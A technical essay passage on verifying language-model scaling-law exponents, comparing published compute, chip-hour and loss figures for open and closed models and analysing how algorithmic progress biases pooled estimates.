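| α = 0.62, β = 0.25 | 4% | 3% | 60% | 34% |

At 10^24 FLOP the reducible loss is about 0.14, so a difference of one percentage point changes the loss by only about 0.001. Models within a factor of two of the optimal size are therefore almost useless for separating α from β. At a factor of ten the largest differences are about 0.03, which is measurable. A model a tenth of the optimal size could rule out the last pair but could hardly distinguish the first two. Distinguishing those two would take an oversized model trained on too little data, which developers have little reason to pay for.

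*Practical Scaling Laws* recommends measuring α by varying model size with abundant data, and β by varying training length with large models. Even then, the measured exponents depend on the formula being fitted. The paper's formula has separate terms for training length and the amount of distinct text, but each token appeared only once in the Chinchilla runs, so the two terms could not be estimated separately from them. The 95% interval for the training-length exponent ran from 0.11 to 5.1.

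For such runs, how useful a compute record is depends on the exponent being checked. If N, E and the size term are known for two runs of the same large model, the record gives D, and the relative error of β is again √2σ/R, where R is now the number of orders of magnitude between the two amounts of data. α is estimated mainly from the parameter counts, so the record is needed only to confirm that every model had as much data as its developer reported.

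## Open models with both operation counts and hardware records

For a few large models, developers have published the weights, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours, so outsiders can compare 6ND with the compute estimated from chip-hours. This comparison checks only the compute figure. Testing a scaling law's predictions of the best model size for a given budget and the finished model's loss requires other evidence.

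### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta describes its largest open dense transformer in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute figure matches the 6ND rule:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips in the model card, the technical summary released with the weights. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16, which Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the published N and D imply a utilization of 35%.

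Meta measured a higher utilization during training: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% when training on very long texts. At 40% utilization, the chip-hours correspond to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than 6ND. At the measured speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, 16,384 chips would perform 6ND operations in 67 days, but the chip-hours amount to 78 days on that many chips.

Interruptions explain part of the gap, because the measured utilization applies only while training is running. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected. It reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so interruptions could account for up to a tenth of the chip-hours.

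Another part may come from operations that 6ND leaves out. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than 6N per token, mainly because it includes the comparisons between tokens. Each token only needs to be compared with earlier ones, so leaving out the unnecessary half of the comparisons reduces the addition to about 4%. If Meta's utilization figures include the extra 9% and useful training took up 93% of the time, the calculated training time rises from 67 days to 78 and the gap disappears.

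Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of longer text, raising the context from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in six stages. If the 15.6 trillion excludes these tokens, they add 5% to 6ND. The actual increase in operations would be larger because 6ND omits the comparisons between tokens, which add at least two thirds to the operations per token at the full context length. The chip-hours may also include post-training, since the model card describes them as the total time required for training each model. Together, these could account for more than the whole gap, so the gap is no reason to doubt N or D.

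N can be counted from the weights, so the comparison is a check on D. At the measured speed, the chip-hours allow at most 18.3 trillion tokens under the 6ND rule. A 16% error in compute is small enough for a useful test of γ, since separating the rival Chinchilla values with two models a hundredfold apart requires errors below a factor of about 1.3. However, Meta supplied all the figures, and the measured speed is itself based on tokens per second. The agreement therefore mainly shows that Meta's speed, chip-hours and token count are consistent with one another.

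Secondary reports can introduce larger errors than this. Notebookcheck attributes 39.3 million chip-hours to the 405B model, but the model card gives that figure as the total for the 8B, 70B and 405B models. Notebookcheck also gives the number of training tokens as 16.55 trillion, which was the number Meta predicted would be best, not the number used. Together, the two figures imply a utilization of 29%, which is low but plausible, so a consistency check would not expose the mistakes.

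### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in the formats used here. The operation count is

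6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The implied utilization is 35% at the BF16 peak speed and 17% at the peak speed for the 8-bit format FP8, which is twice the BF16 peak. DeepSeek used both higher- and lower-precision formats, so the appropriate peak is between the two. For example, if four fifths of the operations were in FP8, utilization would be 21%. The true operation count is somewhat higher than 6ND because DeepSeek used extra computation to train the model to predict tokens beyond the next one.

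Someone who knew only the chip-hours would get a better estimate by assuming 16-bit arithmetic than by assuming FP8, the format actually used. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit matrix-unit speed when a developer does not disclose the format and the chip supports 16-bit operations. With a utilization of 40%, this gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 15% above the operation count. Using the FP8 speed with the same utilization gives 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 times the operation count. The 16-bit estimate is closer because its peak speed is too low, which offsets a utilization that is too high.

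The chip-hours show that N in the operation count should include only the active parameters. With all 671 billion parameters, 6ND would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times what the chips could have performed in that time even at full FP8 speed.

The record is weaker evidence about D. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek may have calculated the total this way, from a measured rate and the number of tokens, instead of adding up the hours in its logs. If so, the total can't be used to check D, because it would have agreed with any value of D. A cloud company's record of when the 2,048 chips were in use would not have this problem.

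### Olmo 3 and Marin 32B

Two fully open models from 2025 provide more detail. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs of their models along with the weights, so outsiders can check both N and D directly. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the main phase of pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It took about 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes, for a total of 977,000 chip-hours.

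| Model | 6ND (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Utilization implied at BF16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.29 × 10^24 | 2.664 million | 35% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.06 × 10^24 | 0.977 million | 30% |

Assuming a utilization of 33% for all three models would give hardware counts within 10% of 6ND. This is much closer than Epoch AI's factor of three for Confident figures, but three models are too few to justify a general rule. The same calculation gives a utilization of 43% for Llama 2-70B, and Reflection AI reports 21% for Beam.

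The cost of Olmo 3 is also a misleading guide to its pre-training compute. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the project cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, which implies 1.38 million chip-hours. That is 41% more than the main pre-training phase used, because the cost covers all 1,024 chips for 56 days, including post-training and evaluation.

Even with complete records, it can be unclear what to count as D. In a later phase, Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies of the 32B model on 100 billion tokens each and merged them. D for that phase could be the 200 billion tokens the chips processed or the 100 billion used to train each copy.

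Marin, an open research project, has published the training logs and code for its 32-billion-parameter model. Marin trained the finished model on 6.437 trillion tokens, which gives an operation count of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A hardware count would be complicated because the chips changed during training. Marin began on four groups of Google's v5p chips that Google could reclaim at any time, dropped to three groups at step 18,500 and moved to v4 chips at step 21,010. An analyst would need the time spent on each type of chip and the peak speed of each. The token total also excludes diagnostic restarts and an abandoned attempt at the final training phase, both of which used chip-hours.

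Neither model is enough by itself to test a compute exponent. Olmo 3 has only two sizes, while estimating E, K and γ requires at least three. Its 32B model was also trained on 172 tokens per parameter in its main phase, far above the usual optimum of about 20. Marin's network design changed partway through training, as *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) also describes, so its final loss reflects more than one recipe.

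### Llama 3's predicted best size

Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B using a scaling ladder. It trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Using the parabola method of Hoffmann and colleagues, it found the best number of tokens for each budget and fitted a power law:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

This corresponds to an allocation exponent a of about 0.47. Extending the law to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest budget in the ladder, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

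The rounded constants do not reproduce Meta's prediction of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. They give 605 billion parameters and 10.5 trillion tokens. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, extracted the ladder's data points from Meta's figure and obtained an exponent of 0.537. With that value, the law gives 401 billion parameters and 15.8 trillion tokens. At a compute budget this far beyond the experiments, a difference of 0.007 in the exponent changes the recommended amount of data by a factor of 1.5. Meta's prediction is also slightly inconsistent, since it would require 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% more than the stated budget.

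The finished model has almost exactly the predicted number of parameters because Meta used the prediction to choose its size, so the match is not evidence that the prediction was right. Testing the prediction would require a second training run with the same budget and recipe but a much larger or smaller model.

Czech and colleagues fitted the standard formula directly to the ladder. Their fit implies an optimum of roughly 10 trillion tokens and 630 billion parameters, which means Meta's parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. A parabola only approximates the true curve of loss against model size, and most of the disagreement came from budgets where the tested sizes were not centred on the best one or where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum. When Czech and colleagues excluded those budgets, the two methods gave nearly the same answer.

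The finished model's loss could not settle this disagreement. Czech and colleagues estimate that choosing the wrong size wasted 6.5% of the compute. With a γ of 0.178, that equals 1.2% more reducible loss, or less than 0.001 in total loss if the constants from the Chinchilla replication apply. Meta also noticed that the curves flattened near the minimum as budgets grew, and concluded that the exact size mattered little. The direct fit is also uncertain, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found formulas that fit this ladder about equally well but extrapolate very differently.

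Czech and colleagues estimate that the wasted compute cost $1.4 million, assuming 50% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, 6.5% of Meta's actual chip-hours would cost $4.0 million. Meta's actual utilization was below 50%, which explains part of the difference. The rest seems to come from the assumed peak speed, because the $1.4 million figure matches a calculation with the H100's peak FP8 speed, which is twice its peak speed in BF16, the format Meta used for training.

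### Forecasts of GPT-4's loss and Llama 3's benchmark scores

The best-known forecast of a large model's loss is older than any of these models. OpenAI describes it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but with "at most 10,000x less compute". This is the compute law in different notation, with a for K, b for −γ and c for E. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It reports that the law predicted the final loss on its own internal code, which was not part of the training data, with high accuracy.

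OpenAI plotted the result against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. This rescaling leaves γ unchanged, as would an equal proportional error in every compute figure. It affects only the constant K, which becomes GPT-4's reducible loss. OpenAI could therefore show how quickly the loss fell without revealing how much compute it had used.

An outsider could estimate γ from the points on the graph, but would have to trust the compute values plotted on the horizontal axis. OpenAI published no parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours for these models, so outsiders wouldn't notice if the way compute was counted drifted between models. The text used to measure the loss is also private. The forecast is evidence that OpenAI could predict its own results, but outsiders cannot use it to check an exponent. They must also take OpenAI's word that it made the prediction before it had the result.

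Meta published more about the Llama 3 ladder, but the forecast it highlights is for ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first related the log-probability of the correct answers to training compute, using only models from the ladder. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating log-probability to accuracy, adding Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. The forecast slightly underestimated the final model's performance.

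This is a weak test of γ. An S-shaped curve flattens near the top, so a large error in the predicted log-probability may barely change the predicted accuracy. After post-training, Llama 3.1 405B answers 96.9% of the questions correctly. The recipe also changed between the ladder and the final run. Meta used a fixed batch size of no more than 4 million tokens at each ladder budget, but raised it to 16 million during the final run. It also adjusted the data mixture during that run and averaged several checkpoints at the end. Any of these changes could cause a difference between predicted and actual loss.

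### Marin's Delphi forecast

Delphi is a series of models that Marin trained with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a law fitted to the smaller models, using 300 times less compute than the largest run, predicted that run's final loss to within 0.2%. Marin registered the forecast in advance, so outsiders can check that it came before the result.

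The published details are also precise enough to show how Marin counted compute. The table compares the largest model with the one described in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

| | Smaller model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^20 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Parameters | 6.70 billion | 24.96 billion |
| Tokens | 6.96 billion | 628 billion |
| 6ND (FLOP) | 2.80 × 10^20 | 9.41 × 10^22 |
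| Stated compute divided by 6ND | 1.071 | 1.063 |
| Fuller operation count divided by 6ND | 1.071 | 1.062 |

The fuller count includes comparisons between all pairs of tokens in a sequence and leaves out the input embeddings. It matches both stated totals to within 0.1%, so Marin probably used a count of this kind. Using 6ND instead would change the exponent γ by only about 0.1%, because the stated compute grows by a factor of 333 between these two models and 6ND grows by a factor of 336.

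These totals are still operation counts. An outsider would have to get evidence about the hardware from the training logs, which Marin links to every row of the data behind its graphs. Such logs usually record how long each step took, and that time, together with the number and type of chips, gives a hardware count.

A forecast over this distance with an error of 0.2% would distinguish between curves like the two Chinchilla fits, which have γ of about 0.155 and 0.178. Their predicted losses differ by only 0.15% at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, but by 2% at 10^23. If the loss and its slope at 3 × 10^20 FLOP were known exactly, and the replication's constants applied, a 0.2% error in loss at 10^23 would correspond to an error of 0.004 in γ, half the 0.008 needed to improve on the Chinchilla experiments.

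The forecast tests E, K and γ together, and errors in them can cancel. Under the same assumptions, misjudging the slope at 3 × 10^20 FLOP by 1% would also change the predicted loss by 0.2%. Random variation could also affect the comparison, since Marin trained only one model at 10^23 FLOP.

*Meta Models* (2026) examines Delphi's forecasts more broadly, comparing predictions for seven runs left out of the fit (three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23). It uses the average loss across the text collections in the Paloma benchmark. Marin's forecasts had an average error of 0.018, whereas 0.2% of a typical loss would be about 0.005. The headline result may therefore be better than the average one, or may refer to different text.

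The standard Chinchilla formula did much worse. *Meta Models* fitted it to the 81 runs with budgets up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and its predictions for the seven larger runs had an average error of 0.149. The same paper's best method combined this formula with a general-purpose prediction model, which learned to correct the formula's errors from each run's settings. This method had an average error of 0.009, although its error at 10^23 FLOP was 0.032. A good forecast therefore supports the curve and fitting method used to make it, but does not validate the α and β that someone else obtains from the same runs.

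Marin has since tried a similar forecast on a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 about a month before the run finished, and that the actual loss was lower. Although a developer would welcome the lower loss, it still counts as prediction error in a test of the scaling law.

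## Comparing models from different developers and years

One developer's models rarely span enough compute to determine γ precisely, so an analyst might pool published models from many developers. Pooling widens the range of compute, which reduces the effect of random errors in the compute figures, but it also mixes training recipes. Later models are usually trained with more compute and better recipes, so an analyst who plots loss against compute alone would attribute the whole improvement to compute.

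### How algorithmic progress inflates the exponent

Suppose that the compute of a typical new model grows g-fold each year, and that better recipes make each unit of compute h times as effective each year. A model trained t years later then performs like one trained with the original recipe and (gh)^t times the compute. Its reducible loss, l, follows

ln l = constant − γt(ln g + ln h)

The analyst sees only the growth in actual compute, which adds t ln g to ln C. Dividing the fall in ln l by this rise gives

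apparent γ = γ(1 + ln h/ln g)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the apparent exponent is 68% too high. A true γ of 0.178 would look like 0.30, and halving the reducible loss would seem to take 10 times the compute instead of 49. If efficiency grows sixfold, the apparent exponent more than doubles, to 0.38. Slower growth in compute increases the bias. In Epoch AI's database, compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate threefold growth in efficiency would inflate γ by 77%. More models, a longer period or perfect compute records would not reduce the bias, because it depends only on the two growth rates.

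Actual models released in the same year differ widely in compute, which weakens the bias. If these differences are unrelated to the quality of the recipe, the formula becomes

apparent γ = γ(1 + R² ln h/ln g)

where R² is the share of the variation in ln C that release dates account for. If dates account for half of it, the 68% inflation falls to 34%.

The obvious remedy is to add a time trend to the fit, but the compute exponent γ is then estimated only from differences in compute among models of the same date. This raises its standard error by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²), where R² measures how well date predicts log compute. If R² is 0.9, the standard error roughly triples. If every model lay exactly on the compute trend, the fit could not separate γ from h, the factor by which algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute. With fivefold growth in compute, a γ of 0.178 and an h of 3 would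 produce the same losses as a γ of 0.154 and an h of 4.6. Choosing between these two Chinchilla exponents would therefore require knowing h to better than a factor of 1.5.

### The 2024 study of published models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a time trend to try to separate the two effects. They collected over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 tested on the standard text collections WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. For about 231 of them, they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. These models span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute, and over half are not transformers.

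The fitted formula adds yearly progress to both terms of the standard one:

L = (A/N^α) e^(−ut) + (B/D^β) e^(−vt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v measure how fast better recipes shrink the size and data terms. A and B can differ between text collections. The formula has no irreducible-loss term because the data were not sufficient to estimate one.

| Constant | Estimate | 95% interval |
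|---|---|---|
| α | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| β | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| u | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| v | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

Dividing each trend by its exponent gives the rate at which better training methods increase the effective model size or amount of data. The rates are 0.06 a year for size and 0.90 for data, which add up to 0.96. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Ho and colleagues report a halving time of about 8 months, with a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22, so h, the yearly efficiency factor, could be anywhere from 1.5 to 64.

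Ho and colleagues summarize their exponents as a loss that falls roughly as C^(−1/20). They compare this with Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.048 and a figure of about 0.3 from Hoffmann and colleagues, but the 0.3 describes α and β, and the matching compute exponent is 0.154. Applying γ = αβ/(α+β) to the estimates in the table gives 0.025, half of 1/20. The 0.025 exponent describes the whole loss, as Kaplan and colleagues' exponent does but the 0.154 does not.

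The exponents disagree much less when they all describe the whole loss. Under the law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs, the loss falls locally as C^(−0.085) at 10^18 FLOP, C^(−0.050) at 1.3 × 10^20 and C^(−0.027) at 10^22. About 80% of the models with known compute in the 2024 dataset lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. A fit without E could therefore produce an exponent between 0.025 and 0.05 even if γ were 0.178.

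Ho and colleagues note that the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves are hard to tell apart because their slopes are similar over most of this range. They doubt that leaving out E explains the low exponents, because adding it barely changed α and β. But the fitted E for WikiText-103 was zero, so this check hardly tested the explanation.

### Whether the fit separates progress from scale

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of better algorithms and larger models are hard to separate because the two arrived together. Their estimates confirm this. The intervals for u and v both include zero, resamples with a high u tend to have a low v, and only the combined trend is reliably positive.

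Ho and colleagues also tried a version that uses total compute in place of N and D. It gave a compute exponent of 0.004, meaning that ten times the compute would lower the loss by only 1%, and a halving time of one to five months. They reject this version, partly because the ratio of parameters to data varied by five orders of magnitude among the models, which makes total compute a poor predictor of loss. The fit may also have failed. Its mean squared error on held-out models was 0.72, compared with 0.049 for the preferred version. The preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variance in loss, which implies a total variance of roughly 0.54. Predicting the average loss for every model would therefore have been more accurate than using the compute-only version, so its exponent deserves little weight.

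Even a well-fitted time trend assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what happens if they don't. In a simplified formula with only the data term,

fitted β = β(1 + c)

where c measures how strongly recipe quality rises with the amount of data among models of the same date. It could be positive if the developers with the most data also have the best engineers, or negative if developers with efficient recipes see less need for data. A positive c makes β too high and algorithmic progress look too slow, and a negative c does the reverse. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between recipe quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

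Whitfill points out that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. At first glance, this suggests the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, although Whitfill warns that the values could differ for many other reasons. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, calls this argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

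Selection alone probably doesn't explain a ninefold gap, because c would have to be about −0.89, meaning that a developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries used it about eight times less efficiently. Omitting the irreducible loss is a more likely cause of much of the gap. The omission lowers β and v by similar proportions, so their ratio, which determines the rate of progress, need not change much.

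Differences in training data can also distort the losses. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without increasing the total amount of data, lowered its loss on WikiText by 0.39. That is nearly three times the reducible loss that Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law predicts at 10^24 FLOP. In a pooled dataset, a model trained on text similar to the test text can therefore appear to have used far more compute than it did.

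### Newer estimates of progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduce the confounding by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. They use benchmark scores instead of loss. From 1,324 scores, they estimated a capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k ln C + b

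where k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k in three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. With this slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about six times a year.

The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on which model family supplies the slope, k. The estimates of k were 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which gave efficiency gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the gains ranged from 1 to 50 times a year. Since k describes benchmark performance, it cannot confirm or refute a loss exponent. The dependence on slope does show why using a published h to correct γ can be circular, since observational estimates of h already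 rely on an assumed or fitted slope.

Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses both the recipe and the compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of representative datasets and representative public model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

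Patel and Han measured performance on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because a model's loss on any fixed text depends on how closely its training data resemble that text. The same problem affects any attempt to pool losses from different models. Patel and Han estimate that about two thirds of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from data, the part of training that makes losses hardest to compare.

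The table shows how much each estimate of h would inflate γ if compute grew fivefold a year and release dates accounted for all the variation in compute.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain, h | Apparent γ divided by true γ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) | 1.6 (1.2 to 3.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.1 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Epoch AI, best guess, 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.4 (1.4 to 3.4) |
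| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The estimates cover different things. Epoch AI's guess, for example, includes post-training, while Patel and Han's runs covered only small-scale pre-training. Even the central estimates would require dividing a pooled exponent by a number between 1.4 and 2.4, although the two Chinchilla exponents differ by only about 15%.

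### Recipes that change the exponent

So far, a better recipe has meant a fixed multiplier on compute, which shifts the loss curve sideways. Some recipes may also make the curve steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by training three kinds of network with up to 29 million parameters on the same text. The compute exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components, and 0.067 for an LSTM, a type of network common before the transformer.

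If an old recipe has the exponent γ₁ and a new one has γ₂, the efficiency gain from switching is proportional to C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂), where C is the compute used with the old recipe. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain from switching from the LSTM to the modern transformer, but raises the gain between the two transformers by only about 10%.

The paper extrapolates these curves to 2023 levels of training compute and estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' split between model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues'. The total is very uncertain. With the losses at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, it falls to 485 if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to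 35,860 if the gap is 25% larger. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, over which the effect of scale could change. The experiments are therefore good evidence that changing the architecture can alter γ, but weak evidence about how much this matters for the largest models.

When the gain depends on scale, h has no single value. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares two figures from the same line of research. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold (3.5-fold a year) if compute grew as it did historically, but 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) similarly distinguishes between measuring a new recipe's gain at the newer model's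 compute and at the older model's.

Either measurement works in the confounding formula if the analyst pairs it with the right exponent:

apparent γ = γ₁(1 + ln h_new/ln g) = γ₂(1 + ln h_old/ln g)

Here g is the ratio of the two models' compute, h_new is the gain at the newer model's compute and h_old is the gain at the older model's. Suppose the older model is an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP and the newer one is a modern transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. The fitted curves give a gain of 7 times at the LSTM's compute and 91 times at the transformer's. Both versions of the formula then give an apparent exponent of 0.13, which is higher than either network's true exponent.

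Better data may lower the scaling exponent. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have limited capacity, while large models can learn from lower-quality text and need more of it. If so, a recipe with better data would have a lower loss at small scale, but its loss would fall more slowly as scale increases.

The 2024 study tested whether the exponents changed over time and concluded that the effect was negligible, but the test may have been too weak to detect a change. In the paper's formula, each exponent changes in proportion to the logarithm of the calendar year, which rose by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. The fitted rates were 0.01 or less, so the exponents could hardly have moved.

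### Whether there is a single exponent to check

If the exponent depends on the training recipe, there is arguably no general value to confirm or refute. The Chinchilla exponents describe a 2022 recipe, so a current model could depart from them even if the original fit was correct. Values vary widely even among transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that its exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.154 came from different data and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The gap between Hoffmann and colleagues' value and the others is larger than the gap between LSTMs and transformers in the paper's own experiments.

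The objection rules out a universal exponent, but outsiders can still test the narrower claim that an exponent fitted to small models holds for larger models with the same recipe. Developers rely on this claim when they use a scaling ladder to plan a large run. Many changes to a recipe seem to leave the exponent nearly the same. Replacing the 2017-style components with modern ones changed it by only 0.004, and switching between two common optimizers made little difference.

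An analyst can still combine families by giving each its own constant K while assuming that they share γ. Recipe improvements that only shift a family's curve sideways then don't affect the estimate of γ, and neither does an error that scales all of a family's compute figures equally, such as a wrong assumption about utilization. However, only differences in compute within each family help to estimate γ. If E is known and each family has two models whose compute differs a hundredfold, with independent errors of the size that Epoch AI labels Confident, one family gives γ to within 21% and eight give it to within about 7%. Eight families would be just enough to separate the two Chinchilla exponents, but more would be needed if γ could differ between families.

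The models in each family must also have a near-optimal split between size and data. The Pythia models, for example, all had the same amount of training data. With D fixed, the data term becomes part of the apparent irreducible loss, and compute grows only with N:

L = (E + B/D^β) + A/N^α

A curve of loss against compute within such a family therefore gives α, which is about twice γ in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. Mistaking α for γ would cause an error as large as the one from a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

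## Closed models: published loss without published compute

Estimating γ requires a loss and a compute figure for each model, and the developers of the largest closed models have usually kept both secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published losses for their base models (the models before post-training) going back to 2022 and 2023, but neither published the compute used for each model.

### Two loss curves

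OpenAI released its loss figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by its chief scientist. Pachocki argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI measured on the same held-out sample of code from its own codebase.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.

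overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the others from the two companies' charts.

| Developer | Model | Loss on the developer's own code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
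| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
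| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 corresponds to 73%. The two companies used different code, so the lower loss does not show that Claude 1 is the better model. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the curves can be compared.

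Even the slopes are hard to compare. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.229, three times the fall of 0.076 from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. As a share of the starting loss, the falls are nearly the same, at 23% and 24%. Neither comparison quite suits a scaling law, which describes reducible loss, and no one has published an irreducible loss for either set of code.

### METR's trend and its possible causes

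METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is roughly four to ten times.

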